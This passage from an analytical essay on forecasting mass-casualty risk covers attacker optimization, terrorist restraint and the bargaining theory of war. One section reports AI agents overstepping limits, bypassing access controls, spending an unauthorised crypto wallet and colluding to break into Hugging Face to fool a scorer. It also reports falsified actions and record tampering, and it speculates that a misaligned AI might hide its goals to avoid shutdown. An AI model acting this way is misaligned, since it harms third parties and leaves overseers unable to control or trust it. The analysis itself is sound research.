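Type B is about twice as likely as type A to succeed for either kind of attacker. Type A has the better overall record only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will think that type A is four times as likely to succeed, and will strengthen defences against it. If the new defences pushed everyone towards type B, the success rate within each group would roughly double.

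Death tolls have the same weakness. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a defender who, by securing one site, makes an attack on another more likely. A run of small attacks may therefore mean that the defender has steered attackers away from the sites that matter most. A thin casualty tail could come from that kind of defence, or from attackers who never discovered the deadlier options. Bier also notes that steering can backfire if it pushes attackers towards methods that are harder to carry out but more lethal. Real attackers have switched targets in response to new defences, though how much this changes the largest death tolls is a separate question.

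By itself, the historical record's dependence on past choices justifies only wider error margins. None of this establishes that historical tails understate the risk. The base rate may be too high if defences have improved since the attacks in the record.

Some evidence also supports using base rates. As *Danger Zone* notes, Clauset and colleagues found that the power-law pattern in terrorism persisted for 40 years despite large political changes. Defences and attackers changed a good deal in that time, so the pattern may be less fragile than the two-site example suggests. But this is weaker evidence about attackers whose abilities are far outside the range seen in that period.

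### Attackers who don't seek the most deaths

A chosen attack differs less from a random hazard when the attacker knows little. In the example of plans A and B, the obvious forecast is correct if the attacker can't investigate either plan. Likewise, an attacker who can't tell which site has weak defences may be no more likely than a storm to hit it.

Other attackers choose their targets carefully but want something besides deaths. Bier suggests that attackers may find the Statue of Liberty or the Sleeping Beauty Castle at Disneyland disproportionately attractive because people around the world recognise them. Convenience also matters. *Danger Zone* cites a study of attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004 in which terrorists were more likely to hit places near their own bases, international borders and symbolic centres of government. These attackers still pose a strategic risk because they can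 respond to defences, but their choices do not necessarily bring death tolls near the casualty ceiling.

Some attackers may act on impulse or make mistakes. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, modelled a defender who does not know whether the attacker will respond to her defences. She divides $675 million among 47 US urban areas, using estimates of the property damage that terrorism could cause in each. A strategic attacker targets the largest expected loss, while a non-strategic one picks among the most valuable areas with fixed probabilities. In the main examples, planning for a strategic attacker did at least as well as planning for a non-strategic one when the chance of facing the non-strategic kind was 73% or lower, and in some cases whatever that chance was. With other budgets the threshold fell as low as 58%,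 and they acknowledge that it can be below 50% in extreme cases.

For sites A and B, if more than two-thirds of attackers choose at random, the defender should treat the threat like a storm and spend everything on B. Assuming that every attacker is strategic is cautious and can lead to a good defence, but it can also produce a poor forecast. If two-thirds of attackers choose a site at random and all the money is spent on B, the average attack kills 70 people, but a forecaster who makes this assumption will predict 100.

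## Why a strong optimizer ends near the maximum it can achieve

An attacker who compares many plans and carries out the best one will usually do better, by his own standards, than one who picks at random. How much better depends on how many plans he compares, how much they differ and how well he judges them. Order statistics, the study of the largest and smallest values in a sample, can quantify this gain. They support the premise that choosing among plans brings harm closer to the casualty ceiling, but only for an attacker who wants deaths, searches widely and judges his options well.

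### The best of many options

Suppose that the harm from the available plans is spread evenly between 0 and a ceiling of 1. A random pick averages 0.5. The best of n plans falls below some value x only if all n of them do, which has a probability of x^n. The average of the best plan is therefore

1 − ∫ x^n dx (from 0 to 1) = n / (n + 1)

This gives 0.9 for nine plans and 0.99 for ninety-nine. Each tenfold increase in search removes about nine-tenths of the remaining gap.

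Death tolls are far less even. Newman shows in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the largest of n draws from a power law grows in proportion to n^(1/(α − 1)), where α − 1 is the survival exponent. With a survival exponent of 1.4, as in the terrorism data, the death toll of the deadliest of 1,000 plans is typically about 140 times the minimum. This multiple varies a lot between samples, with a median of about 180 and a mean of about 440.

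If the minimum is 10 deaths, the median for the deadliest of 1,000 plans is about 1,800 deaths. Clauset and Woodard counted about 1,000 attacks with at least 10 deaths over four decades, the worst of which was the 11 September attack in New York. An attacker who could draw 1,000 plans from this distribution and reliably pick the deadliest would therefore typically do harm on that scale.

The table adds a ceiling of 10,000 deaths to the same power law:

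| Plans compared | Evenly spread plans: average of the best, as a share of the ceiling | Power-law plans: median of the best | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16 deaths | 0.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 69 deaths | 0.7% |
| 100 | 99% | 350 deaths | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,800 deaths | 18% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 9,400 deaths | 94% |
| 100,000 | 99.999% | 10,000 deaths | 100% |

Suppose an attacker picks the deadliest of 100 plans whose death tolls follow a power law up to some ceiling. Doubling the ceiling leaves the median death toll of the chosen plan unchanged, while doubling the toll of every plan doubles it. With 100,000 plans, doubling the ceiling doubles the median, and doubling every plan's toll leaves it unchanged. The historical average is therefore a poor guide to the harm a very strong searcher would cause, and the ceiling, whatever sets it, is a better one.

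With a heavy tail, however, an optimizer has to search a very large number of plans to end near the ceiling. If the ceiling is C times the minimum, reaching it takes roughly C^1.4 random draws. For a ceiling of 10 million deaths and a minimum of 10, that is about 250 million plans.

### Optimization power

A competent planner does not draw plans at random, so the number of plans he considers can understate how much he has searched. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that depends only on the result. Take all the possible outcomes, find the share that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it reached, and express how small that share is in bits:

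optimization power = log2(1 / share)

An agent that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes has exerted 2 bits of optimization, because two of the eight are at least that good. Picking the best of about 1,000 random plans takes about 10 bits, and doubling the number of plans adds one more. Under the power law above, each bit multiplies the death toll by about 1.6 until the toll reaches the ceiling.

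Skill can supply far more bits than random search. Yudkowsky's example is that nobody could match a Shakespeare play by shuffling the letters of a book, even with far more than a trillion tries. Similarly, an attacker who understands how his target works might consider only a handful of plans and find one that a random search would need millions of draws to match.

The measure is an imperfect guide to damage because it uses only the ranking of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains that the second-best of three outcomes scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Ten bits could therefore mean a slight increase in deaths or a huge one. The score also depends on what would have happened without an optimizer, which is hard to specify for a terrorist attack. Separately, a searcher that improves a familiar plan step by step can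 get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes the plan worse even though a very different plan would be much deadlier.

### The optimizer's curse

An attacker who searches widely also misjudges more plans. The plan he rates highest is often one he has overrated, so the result tends to disappoint him. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and a decision-maker estimates each with a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With 30 such options, it would be about 2 too high.

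The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. If those values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment averages 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best of the three options 73% of the time. The 0.54 figure comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced an original estimate of 0.22.

Suppose that an attacker's errors in judging his plans are as large as the real differences between them, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. On average, only half of any apparent advantage is then real. The best-looking of 1,000 plans seems to be 4.6 standard deviations above the mean but is really about 2.3 above it. A flawless judge would have found a plan 3.2 above it. The attacker still gets about 70% of that gain, as much as a flawless judge would get from comparing about 55 plans. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on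 a statistics blog, explains that such errors inflate the estimate of the chosen plan's value but don't make choosing it a bad decision. They slow the attacker's approach to the maximum without preventing it.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, add an independent error to each option's true value and select for a high total. If the tail of the errors is lighter than exponential, stronger selection keeps producing more true value. But if the errors have a heavy tail that outweighs the tail of true values by more than a linear factor, very strong selection yields no more true value than a random pick.

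For true death tolls with a survival exponent of 1.4, this complete failure requires errors with an exponent below 0.4. If the exponent for errors is 1.0 instead, then among plans that look at least 1,000 times as deadly as the minimum, about 16 will look that deadly only because of error for each one that really is. The attacker will usually fail, but over many attempts he will kill far more people than one who chooses at random. Thomas and Kwa doubt their assumption that errors are independent of true values, since more ambitious plans are probably harder to evaluate.

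AI systems also mistake errors for progress. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had AI agents attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The best scores of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, kept improving during the search, but METR retested their final programs and found no gain over the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though their raw scores overstated the gains.

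Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated how far an unreliable checker limits a system that generates many answers and submits one that the checker accepts. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, t the chance that the checker accepts a correct one and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. However many answers the system generates, its success rate on that task cannot exceed

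pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the limit is 50%. Fifty attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer, but the system would submit a wrong one half the time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model, eventually produced at least one correct answer for 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but majority voting selected a correct answer for only about 43%.

Repeated attempts also tend to fail in the same places. On average, the model solved a problem in 27% of attempts, which would give a 96% chance of success within ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. The actual success rate within ten tries was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, 1,000 plans that share one mistaken assumption are worth much less than 1,000 independent plans.

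### Feedback and first attempts

More computing improves AI results on tasks where the system can test its work. In cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success rates rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the number of tokens (units of text) a model could use. Progress on hard tasks therefore takes many more tokens, but the total gain can be large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), when the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of cyber tasks that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14.

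The gains from a larger token budget vary greatly by task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on hard mathematics problems, while raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points on medical conversations.

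Feedback helped models substantially on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. When models could submit repeated answers, their success rate rose by 25 points over their first answers if they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if they didn't.

Someone planning an unprecedented attack is mostly like the models without feedback, because he can test components and run simulations but cannot rehearse the whole event with real victims and defenders. In Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, but an attacker rarely gets ten attempts at a large attack.

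A good plan can also fail in execution. If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, all of them succeed only 36% of the time. Suppose this plan would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded, while a five-step plan with equally reliable steps would kill 5,000. The expected death tolls are about 3,600 and 3,900, so an attacker who wants to maximize expected deaths should choose the simpler plan, although its maximum death toll is only half as high. An AI that made each step more reliable could therefore lead the attacker to switch to the more ambitious plan, even without finding any new options.

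### Stopping at "good enough"

Some agents stop searching when they find an acceptable option. Suppose an attacker draws plans from the power law with a minimum of 10 deaths and takes the first that would kill at least 100. He will examine about 25 plans on average, and the median death toll of the plan he chooses will be about 160. A tool that examines plans 1,000 times as fast would let him finish sooner but would not lead him to a deadlier plan. For such an agent, the death toll depends much more on the threshold than on the ceiling or the speed of the search.

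A maximizer may also stop early because searching takes effort. Suppose again that plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the attacker finds examining another plan worth the effort only if it adds at least 0.01 to the harm he can expect. A tenth plan would add only 0.009, so he does best to examine nine and expect 0.9. If the effort falls so that a gain of 0.0001 is enough, he does best to examine 99 and expect 0.99. Cheap AI labour could therefore bring this kind of attacker closer to the ceiling without changing what he wants. It would not do so for an attacker with a fixed threshold, unless easier planning led him to raise it.

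### When the objective is something other than deaths

An optimizer maximizes its own objective, so deaths approach their maximum only if the objective is to kill as many people as possible, or if the best way to achieve a different objective happens to do so.

Suppose an attacker picks whichever of 1,000 plans would bring the most publicity. If publicity and deaths both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, his choice will average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for publicity but only 1.0 above it for deaths. If they are uncorrelated, the expected death toll will be no higher than for a random plan, however many plans he considers. If the correlation is negative, considering more plans will reduce the expected death toll.

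A correlation observed among ordinary plans may also not hold among extreme ones. For example, publicity may rise with deaths over the range of past attacks but level off beyond it, or a misaligned AI's goal may be harmless when pursued on a small scale and deadly on a large one.

### How much better a new searcher would be

Since past attackers also compared their options, what matters for a forecast is how much further a new attacker would search.

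Suppose that each recorded attack was the deadliest of m plans, and that a new attacker compares k times as many plans from the same distribution. His attack will be as deadly, on average, as the deadliest of k recorded attacks. Far out in the tail, the chance of reaching any given death toll rises by a factor of k, until the toll nears the maximum achievable. The typical death toll rises by a factor of k^(1/1.4), which is about 5 for k = 10 and 27 for k = 100. The slope of the tail stays the same, so we can't infer how thoroughly past attackers searched from the exponent of 2.4 for terrorist attacks.

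Nobody has measured k for AI-assisted attacks, but researchers have measured it for ordinary technical work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those who used an earlier model, Opus 4.6. If this 1.8-fold gain carried over to the search for attacks, it would multiply the typical death toll by about 1.5. But the pilot compared two AI models, and the gain over an attacker with no AI could be much larger.

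Other evidence suggests that AI agents can search quickly but still stop finding improvements. In METR's NanoGPT study, a 1% speed-up cost about $2,500 in human labour. Agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget limit that ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. METR suggests this is because agents can find only some types of improvement, so running one twice does not double the gain. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

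These limits may not last. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional computing than older ones, so k could grow both because each model searches better and because attackers can run longer searches.

Comparing more plans would probably help most the attackers who had compared the fewest. In the power-law example with a ceiling of 10,000 deaths, a small group that goes from comparing 10 plans to 1,000 raises its median death toll from 69 to 1,800. A general staff that has already compared 10,000 plans has a median at 94% of the ceiling, so further search can raise it by at most about 7%.

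## Why most terrorists have held back, and whether AI would

Attackers will look for the deadliest plan only if they want to kill many people, and many terrorists have mainly wanted something else. If those terrorists could have killed more people but chose not to, their death tolls understate how many people an attacker without their reasons for restraint could kill with the same weapons.

### The case that low death tolls were a choice

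Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, made the best-known argument that terrorists held back. Jenkins (1975) reasoned in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* that terrorists get their power from spreading fear, which brings publicity for their cause. Miller, in *Catastrophe Update*, quotes him as saying that they "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". The groups active at the time, such as the IRA in Northern Ireland and the Red Brigades in Italy, had not killed in large numbers. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) considered a nuclear explosion one of the least likely terrorist threats. He thought hoaxes and minor nuclear incidents more plausible, since they would cause alarm without the deaths.

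Twenty years later, Jenkins (1996) went further in *Threat of Nuclear Terrorism Is Minimal*, arguing that terrorists could have killed more people with weapons they had owned for decades, if killing had been their only aim. He called their low death tolls "a choice, not a technical limitation". In his account, terrorists worry about alienating the people they see as their supporters, and some have moral qualms. A massacre may also threaten the group's cohesion, or anger the public so much that it backs a government crackdown.

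Extreme violence can split a group. Bale and Ackerman recount in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats* that the atrocities of Algeria's Armed Islamic Group (GIA) so appalled some Islamist fighters that they left and founded a rival organisation. Post writes in *Prospects For Nuclear Terrorism* that many terrorists have an unusually strong need to belong. That need could discourage extreme violence by giving leaders a reason to avoid a split, but it could also make members reluctant to refuse an order.

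Fear of a crackdown explains less of this restraint. Left-wing groups in Cold War Europe wanted to provoke repression because they expected it to turn the public against the state. Bale and Ackerman find it hard to explain why these groups did not use chemical or radioactive materials, which would probably have provoked a crackdown. If the groups wanted one, moral qualms or the wish for sympathy must have restrained them more than fear of a crackdown did.

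Jenkins's argument also applies only to smaller death tolls. Ordinary explosives can kill hundreds of people, so a group that repeatedly killed five or ten may well have chosen to stop there. But according to Bale and Ackerman, killing hundreds of thousands would take nuclear or biological weapons that are exceedingly difficult to obtain and use, so restraint is a poor explanation for why no attack has killed a million.

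### Groups that do want mass casualties

In the 1990s Bruce Hoffman, who had worked under Jenkins at RAND, argued that religious motives were replacing nationalist and ideological ones and would make terrorism much deadlier. He pointed to the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Other writers shared his view, which became known as the "new terrorism" thesis.

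After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jenkins largely gave up his maxim. By 2006, Miller reports, he thought that many terrorists, though not all, wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". In a 2008 book he wrote that terrorism had grown about ten times deadlier every fifteen years. The 11 September attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so at that rate the deadliest attack would have killed about 30,000 by 2016, but none came close. Jenkins still called nuclear terrorism a "long-shot possibility". In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), he again argued that the threat was overblown, while John Lauder, a former CIA official, argued that it was growing.

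Bale and Ackerman agree with Hoffman that religious groups are more likely to use unconventional weapons, but they find large differences between groups of the same faith. Much depends on what a group could lose and whose opinion it cares about:

| Type of group | Reasons to hold back |
|---|---|
| Nationalist and separatist | Its own people live in a territory exposed to retaliation, and it wants foreign support |
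| Far left | It wants public sympathy and picks victims who represent the state or a class |
| Far right | Weaker, since it often leaves its attacks unclaimed or tries to blame the left |
| Islamist with a home territory, such as Hezbollah or Hamas | An enemy could occupy or destroy its land |
| Islamist without one, such as al-Qaeda | It has no territory to lose, though it may still want recruits |
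| Apocalyptic sect | Few, if its members believe they must hasten the end of a corrupt world |
| Insular cult | Few, since it acts on internal pressures and cares little about outsiders |

Holding territory does not reliably restrain a group. Hamas governed Gaza when it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel's retaliation devastated the territory. Bale and Ackerman's prediction concerned unconventional weapons, which Hamas did not use. They also acknowledged that such a group might abandon restraint if it saw no other way to reach its goals.

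Some scholars reject the emphasis on religion. David Rapoport, whose work Bale and Ackerman discuss, points out that non-religious groups were behind most of the earlier plots involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. A group's political goals may be a better guide than religion to how deadly its attacks are. In *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, Talibova and Wayne (2017) compiled 69,540 attacks by 600 organisations between 1970 and 2015. They distinguished groups with limited goals, such as a change of policy or more autonomy, from groups with maximalist goals, such as secession, revolution or an empire. The maximalist groups' attacks were deadlier, even though they targeted governments more often than civilians. Talibova and Wayne also cite a 2009 study by James Piazza, who found that Islamic groups were deadlier than others only insofar as they pursued abstract or universal goals.

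Talibova and Wayne suggest that maximalist groups try to provoke the state into overreacting, which wins them recruits. If so, these groups welcome the crackdown that Jenkins expected terrorists to fear. The study's data cannot show how many people each group could have killed, so they are better evidence that goals and death tolls are linked than that the milder groups held back.

Jenkins's maxim is also partly true by definition. Bale and Ackerman define terrorism as violence meant to influence an audience and class killing for its own sake as mass murder, but a forecast of deaths has to include both.

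The deadliest attacks on record came mainly from attackers who had few of the restraints on Jenkins's list. This limits how much harm the loss of restraint could add. Suppose one attacker in twenty wants as many deaths as possible, and only these attackers cause death tolls above some high level. If the other nineteen had the same means and lost their restraint, attacks above that level would become twenty times as frequent, but the most deaths a single attack could cause would stay the same. Al-Qaeda already wanted mass deaths, so something other than restraint must have kept it from killing more people.

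### Motives for killing everyone

Very few terrorists have wanted to destroy humanity. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) identifies three ideologies that could motivate a group to try to cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation.

One is the belief that a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this cathartic utopianism, citing Aum Shinrikyo as an example. Many people with such beliefs wait for God or fate to destroy the world, so the danger comes from those who think they must do it themselves. Another is extreme environmentalism, whose followers may conclude that other species can flourish only without humans. The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front, for instance, called humanity an "alien species". The last is strong negative utilitarianism, a moral theory that puts reducing suffering above everything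 else. Its followers could regard ending all human life as a kindness, although Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

Even these motives can limit what an attacker will do. The environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it had no use for a method that would make the planet uninhabitable.

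Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private philosophy. They are reassured by how hard it would be to do alone. An attack on that scale would probably need several people, most of whom would have to share the motive. People often join terrorist groups for family loyalty, romance or excitement, but few would accept the end of the world for those reasons. A shared ideology could persuade them, but few ideologies call for extinction, so the need to recruit stops most people who would like to kill everyone.

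A simple model shows how strong this filter can be. Suppose that a would-be attacker approaches people one at a time. Each has a probability q of joining and a probability r of reporting him, and otherwise does nothing. His chance of finding k accomplices before somebody reports him is

(q / (q + r))^k

If 1% of the people a loner approaches would join him and 10% would report him, he has a 1 in 11 chance of finding one accomplice before he is reported, but only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of finding four. If half of a devoted sect's members would join their leader and 1% would report him, his chance of finding four is 92%. The risk of being reported while recruiting therefore stops nearly all loners who need several accomplices but hardly affects a cult, which fits Bale and Ackerman's concern about insular groups.

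Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause such a catastrophe in the near to medium term. They acknowledge that the filter would not stop a "superempowered individual", someone who can act alone because of technology.

### A person with AI

AI could supply the skill and labour that an attacker would otherwise have to recruit. If it replaced three of the loner's four accomplices, his chance of completing the team would rise from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 11. The sect leader's chance would rise only from 92% to 98%. AI would therefore weaken this filter most for isolated people, whose motives are the most varied and the hardest to predict.

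The other restraints depend on what the attacker wants. A separatist who hopes for foreign recognition still needs sympathy, however capable his software is, and still has a population that the enemy could punish. A loner with a private grievance may have no supporters to alienate, and if he expects to die or remain anonymous, a crackdown will not deter him much.

An attacker who uses AI may not have to overcome other people's moral qualms, though AI does not remove the attacker's own. An AI that refused to help, or a developer who noticed the requests, could restore some of that resistance. But this protection depends on who controls the system. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that terrorists who built their own advanced AI could leave out the safeguards.

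Few of the people who no longer needed to recruit others would want to kill millions. Most murderers have a particular victim or enemy in mind, and a better tool does not make them want to kill more people. But if the model is right, the very few who do want to kill millions could become much more dangerous, even if their number didn't grow.

### A misaligned AI

A misaligned AI has no supporters to alienate and no family to protect from reprisals, but it might still hold back for practical reasons. If people discovered its goals, they could retrain it or switch it off, so it might avoid attracting attention. It might also need people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. In some situations, it could get more of what it wanted by bargaining than by attacking.

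These reasons resemble a terrorist's fear of a crackdown, but they would weaken as the AI grew more powerful. Unlike a nationalist movement, which needs its nation for as long as it has a cause, an AI would need human help only until it could manage alone. If that need were the only reason for its restraint, years of harmless behaviour would be poor evidence of how it would act once the need ended.

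Values learned in training could restrain an AI more durably, much as conscience restrains a person who would not kill even if nobody could catch him. An indifferent optimizer, which has no interest in killing, would need to care enough about side effects to give up part of its goal, or pursue it more slowly, when it would otherwise harm people.

### How AI agents have behaved

Recent incidents provide some evidence about how well such learned values hold up. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR relied largely on what companies had made public, so it cannot rule out much worse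 incidents.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own by October 2026. In two of them, what the agent had learned about ethical limits did not stop it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an agent that bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment to complete a task. It questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

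In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. Many had received impossible tasks in a cybersecurity test. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

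Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined. They recognised that the activity was unethical, but they expected the research on cheating to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Under the group filter, a person who tried to recruit hundreds of strangers for a crime would usually meet much more resistance. The agents were copies of a small number of models, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade others. Recruitment might therefore be a weak obstacle for a misaligned AI that could work with copies of itself. But these agents agreed to help cheat on a test, which is weak evidence that they would help to kill.

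Some agents showed restraint, but it did not always last. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Others vetoed a plan to email the real owner of a dataset, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. One agent paused because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems, but it resumed after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

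The setting also mattered. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of task, using the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Restraint that varies this much between settings is hard to rely on in a new one.

The agents in the incident showed little sign of holding back to avoid human attention. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one falsified action. Whenever the agents explained this interest, they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI learned of three of the four cases in Forlini's report only months later, so an agent may not need much caution to go unnoticed.

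In all these cases the harm was a by-product of trying to finish a task or get a good score. The agents behaved like indifferent optimizers, and nothing in their recorded reasoning suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on operational mistakes and on tasks so hard that agents resorted to cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

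Training may have made the problem worse. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that scoring programs rewarded cheating whenever they failed to detect it, which made cheating more likely the next time. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them.

The absence of hostility in these incidents is only modest evidence about more capable systems. None of the tasks gave an agent a reason to injure people, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its actions. An agent that ignores its doubts about breaking into a server might still refuse to endanger lives, because its training may have taught it to treat the two very differently. The incidents suggest that a misaligned AI would be dangerous less because it wanted casualties than because it was willing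 to continue after recognising that its actions were wrong.

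## Why most wars end before one side is destroyed

Most wars stop long before the stronger side has killed everyone it could. Political scientists usually explain this by saying that fighting harms both sides, so each has a reason to bargain and accept a deal. If bargaining kept past death tolls down, a forecast for AI depends partly on whether humans and AIs could bargain too.

### Why some deal usually beats fighting

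In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes two states that dispute a prize worth $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole prize. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both do better than fighting with any split that gives each between $30 and $70.

In general, suppose that state A would win with probability p, and that war would cost A and B the shares c_A and c_B of the prize. Both then prefer peace if A's share of the prize lies between

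p − c_A and p + c_B

This bargaining range is as wide as the total value that fighting would destroy for both states, and wider if they dislike risk. In *Paradigm Shift* (2025), Lake and Wan describe how this view of war as a failure of bargaining replaced an older one in which states simply seek victory.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational states might still fight, one of which is private information. If both states were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Talking may not correct the mistake, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia thought. But Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

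Another is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war but at least one would later have a reason to break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. In the $100 example, no split is safe if attacking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points, because attacking first is then worth more than the two sides' combined costs.

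Shifts in power create a similar problem. Suppose the two states divide a new $100 prize in each of two years, and the winner of a war in the first year takes both prizes. One state is declining but has a 70% chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120 to it.

- If its chance of winning falls to 50% next year, it can still insist on $30 then. The rising state can keep the peace by giving it a little over $90 now.
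- If its chance falls to 10%, it will have no credible threat next year and will get nothing. Even the whole of this year's prize is worth less than $120, so it attacks.

In the second case, both states would do better if the declining one received $65 each year. But once the rising state was strong, it would have no reason to make the second payment.

The last reason is that some stakes are hard to divide, such as which prince should take a throne. Fearon finds this less convincing, because states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Lotteries are another way to settle such disputes, and Mafia families have used them to share out construction contracts.

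### How fighting reveals information

When a war starts because the sides disagree about their strength, fighting tends to resolve that disagreement. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models states that fight and negotiate at the same time. They learn from battles, whose results nobody can fake, and from each other's offers, which may be bluffs. Slantchev credits R. Harrison Wagner with the idea that fighting reveals things ordinary bargaining can't, but thinks Wagner may have overstated it, because battles are hard to interpret and offers can also be very revealing.

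The two sides can reach a deal while still disagreeing about who will win. In Fearon's example, a deal becomes possible once their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 140%. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, each holds out for $60 and they keep fighting. If a lost battle then lowers one side's estimate to 50%, that side will accept $30, and the two demands total $10 less than the amount at stake. This helps explain why total military victory is rare.

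The details of the theory are less certain. Slantchev (2006) corrected a result about how long the sides delay agreement. *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (2011) finds that rivals who can fight and bargain at any moment stand firm instead of making steadily larger concessions.

The Austro-Prussian War of 1866 was a limited war of this sort. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, recounts that the two states fought over which would dominate Germany, and that one battle, at Königgrätz on 3 July, settled the question. The war ended less than two months after it began. Austria gave up its role in German affairs but survived as a great power. A longer war would also have been riskier for Prussia's leader, Bismarck, because France or Russia might have joined Austria's side.

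### Wars that fighting does not settle

Weisiger sorts the wars between states over the past two centuries by how long they lasted and how fast soldiers died. Long wars are those that lasted more than a year.

| Type of war | Examples | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | Falklands, Kosovo | 43% | 2% |
| Short, high intensity | Persian Gulf War | 29% | 3% |
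| Long, low intensity | Vietnam | 18% | 9% |
| Long, high intensity | World wars, Iran–Iraq | 10% | 86% |

He argues that wars caused by misjudged strength can be long or intense but not both, because heavy fighting quickly corrects the mistake. The same goes for wars that leaders start for their own political benefit, since the public eventually sees the losses. Commitment problems cause the longest and deadliest wars. A state that fears its rival's future strength learns nothing in battle that would make it safe to stop, so it keeps fighting until it has removed the threat or can't go on.

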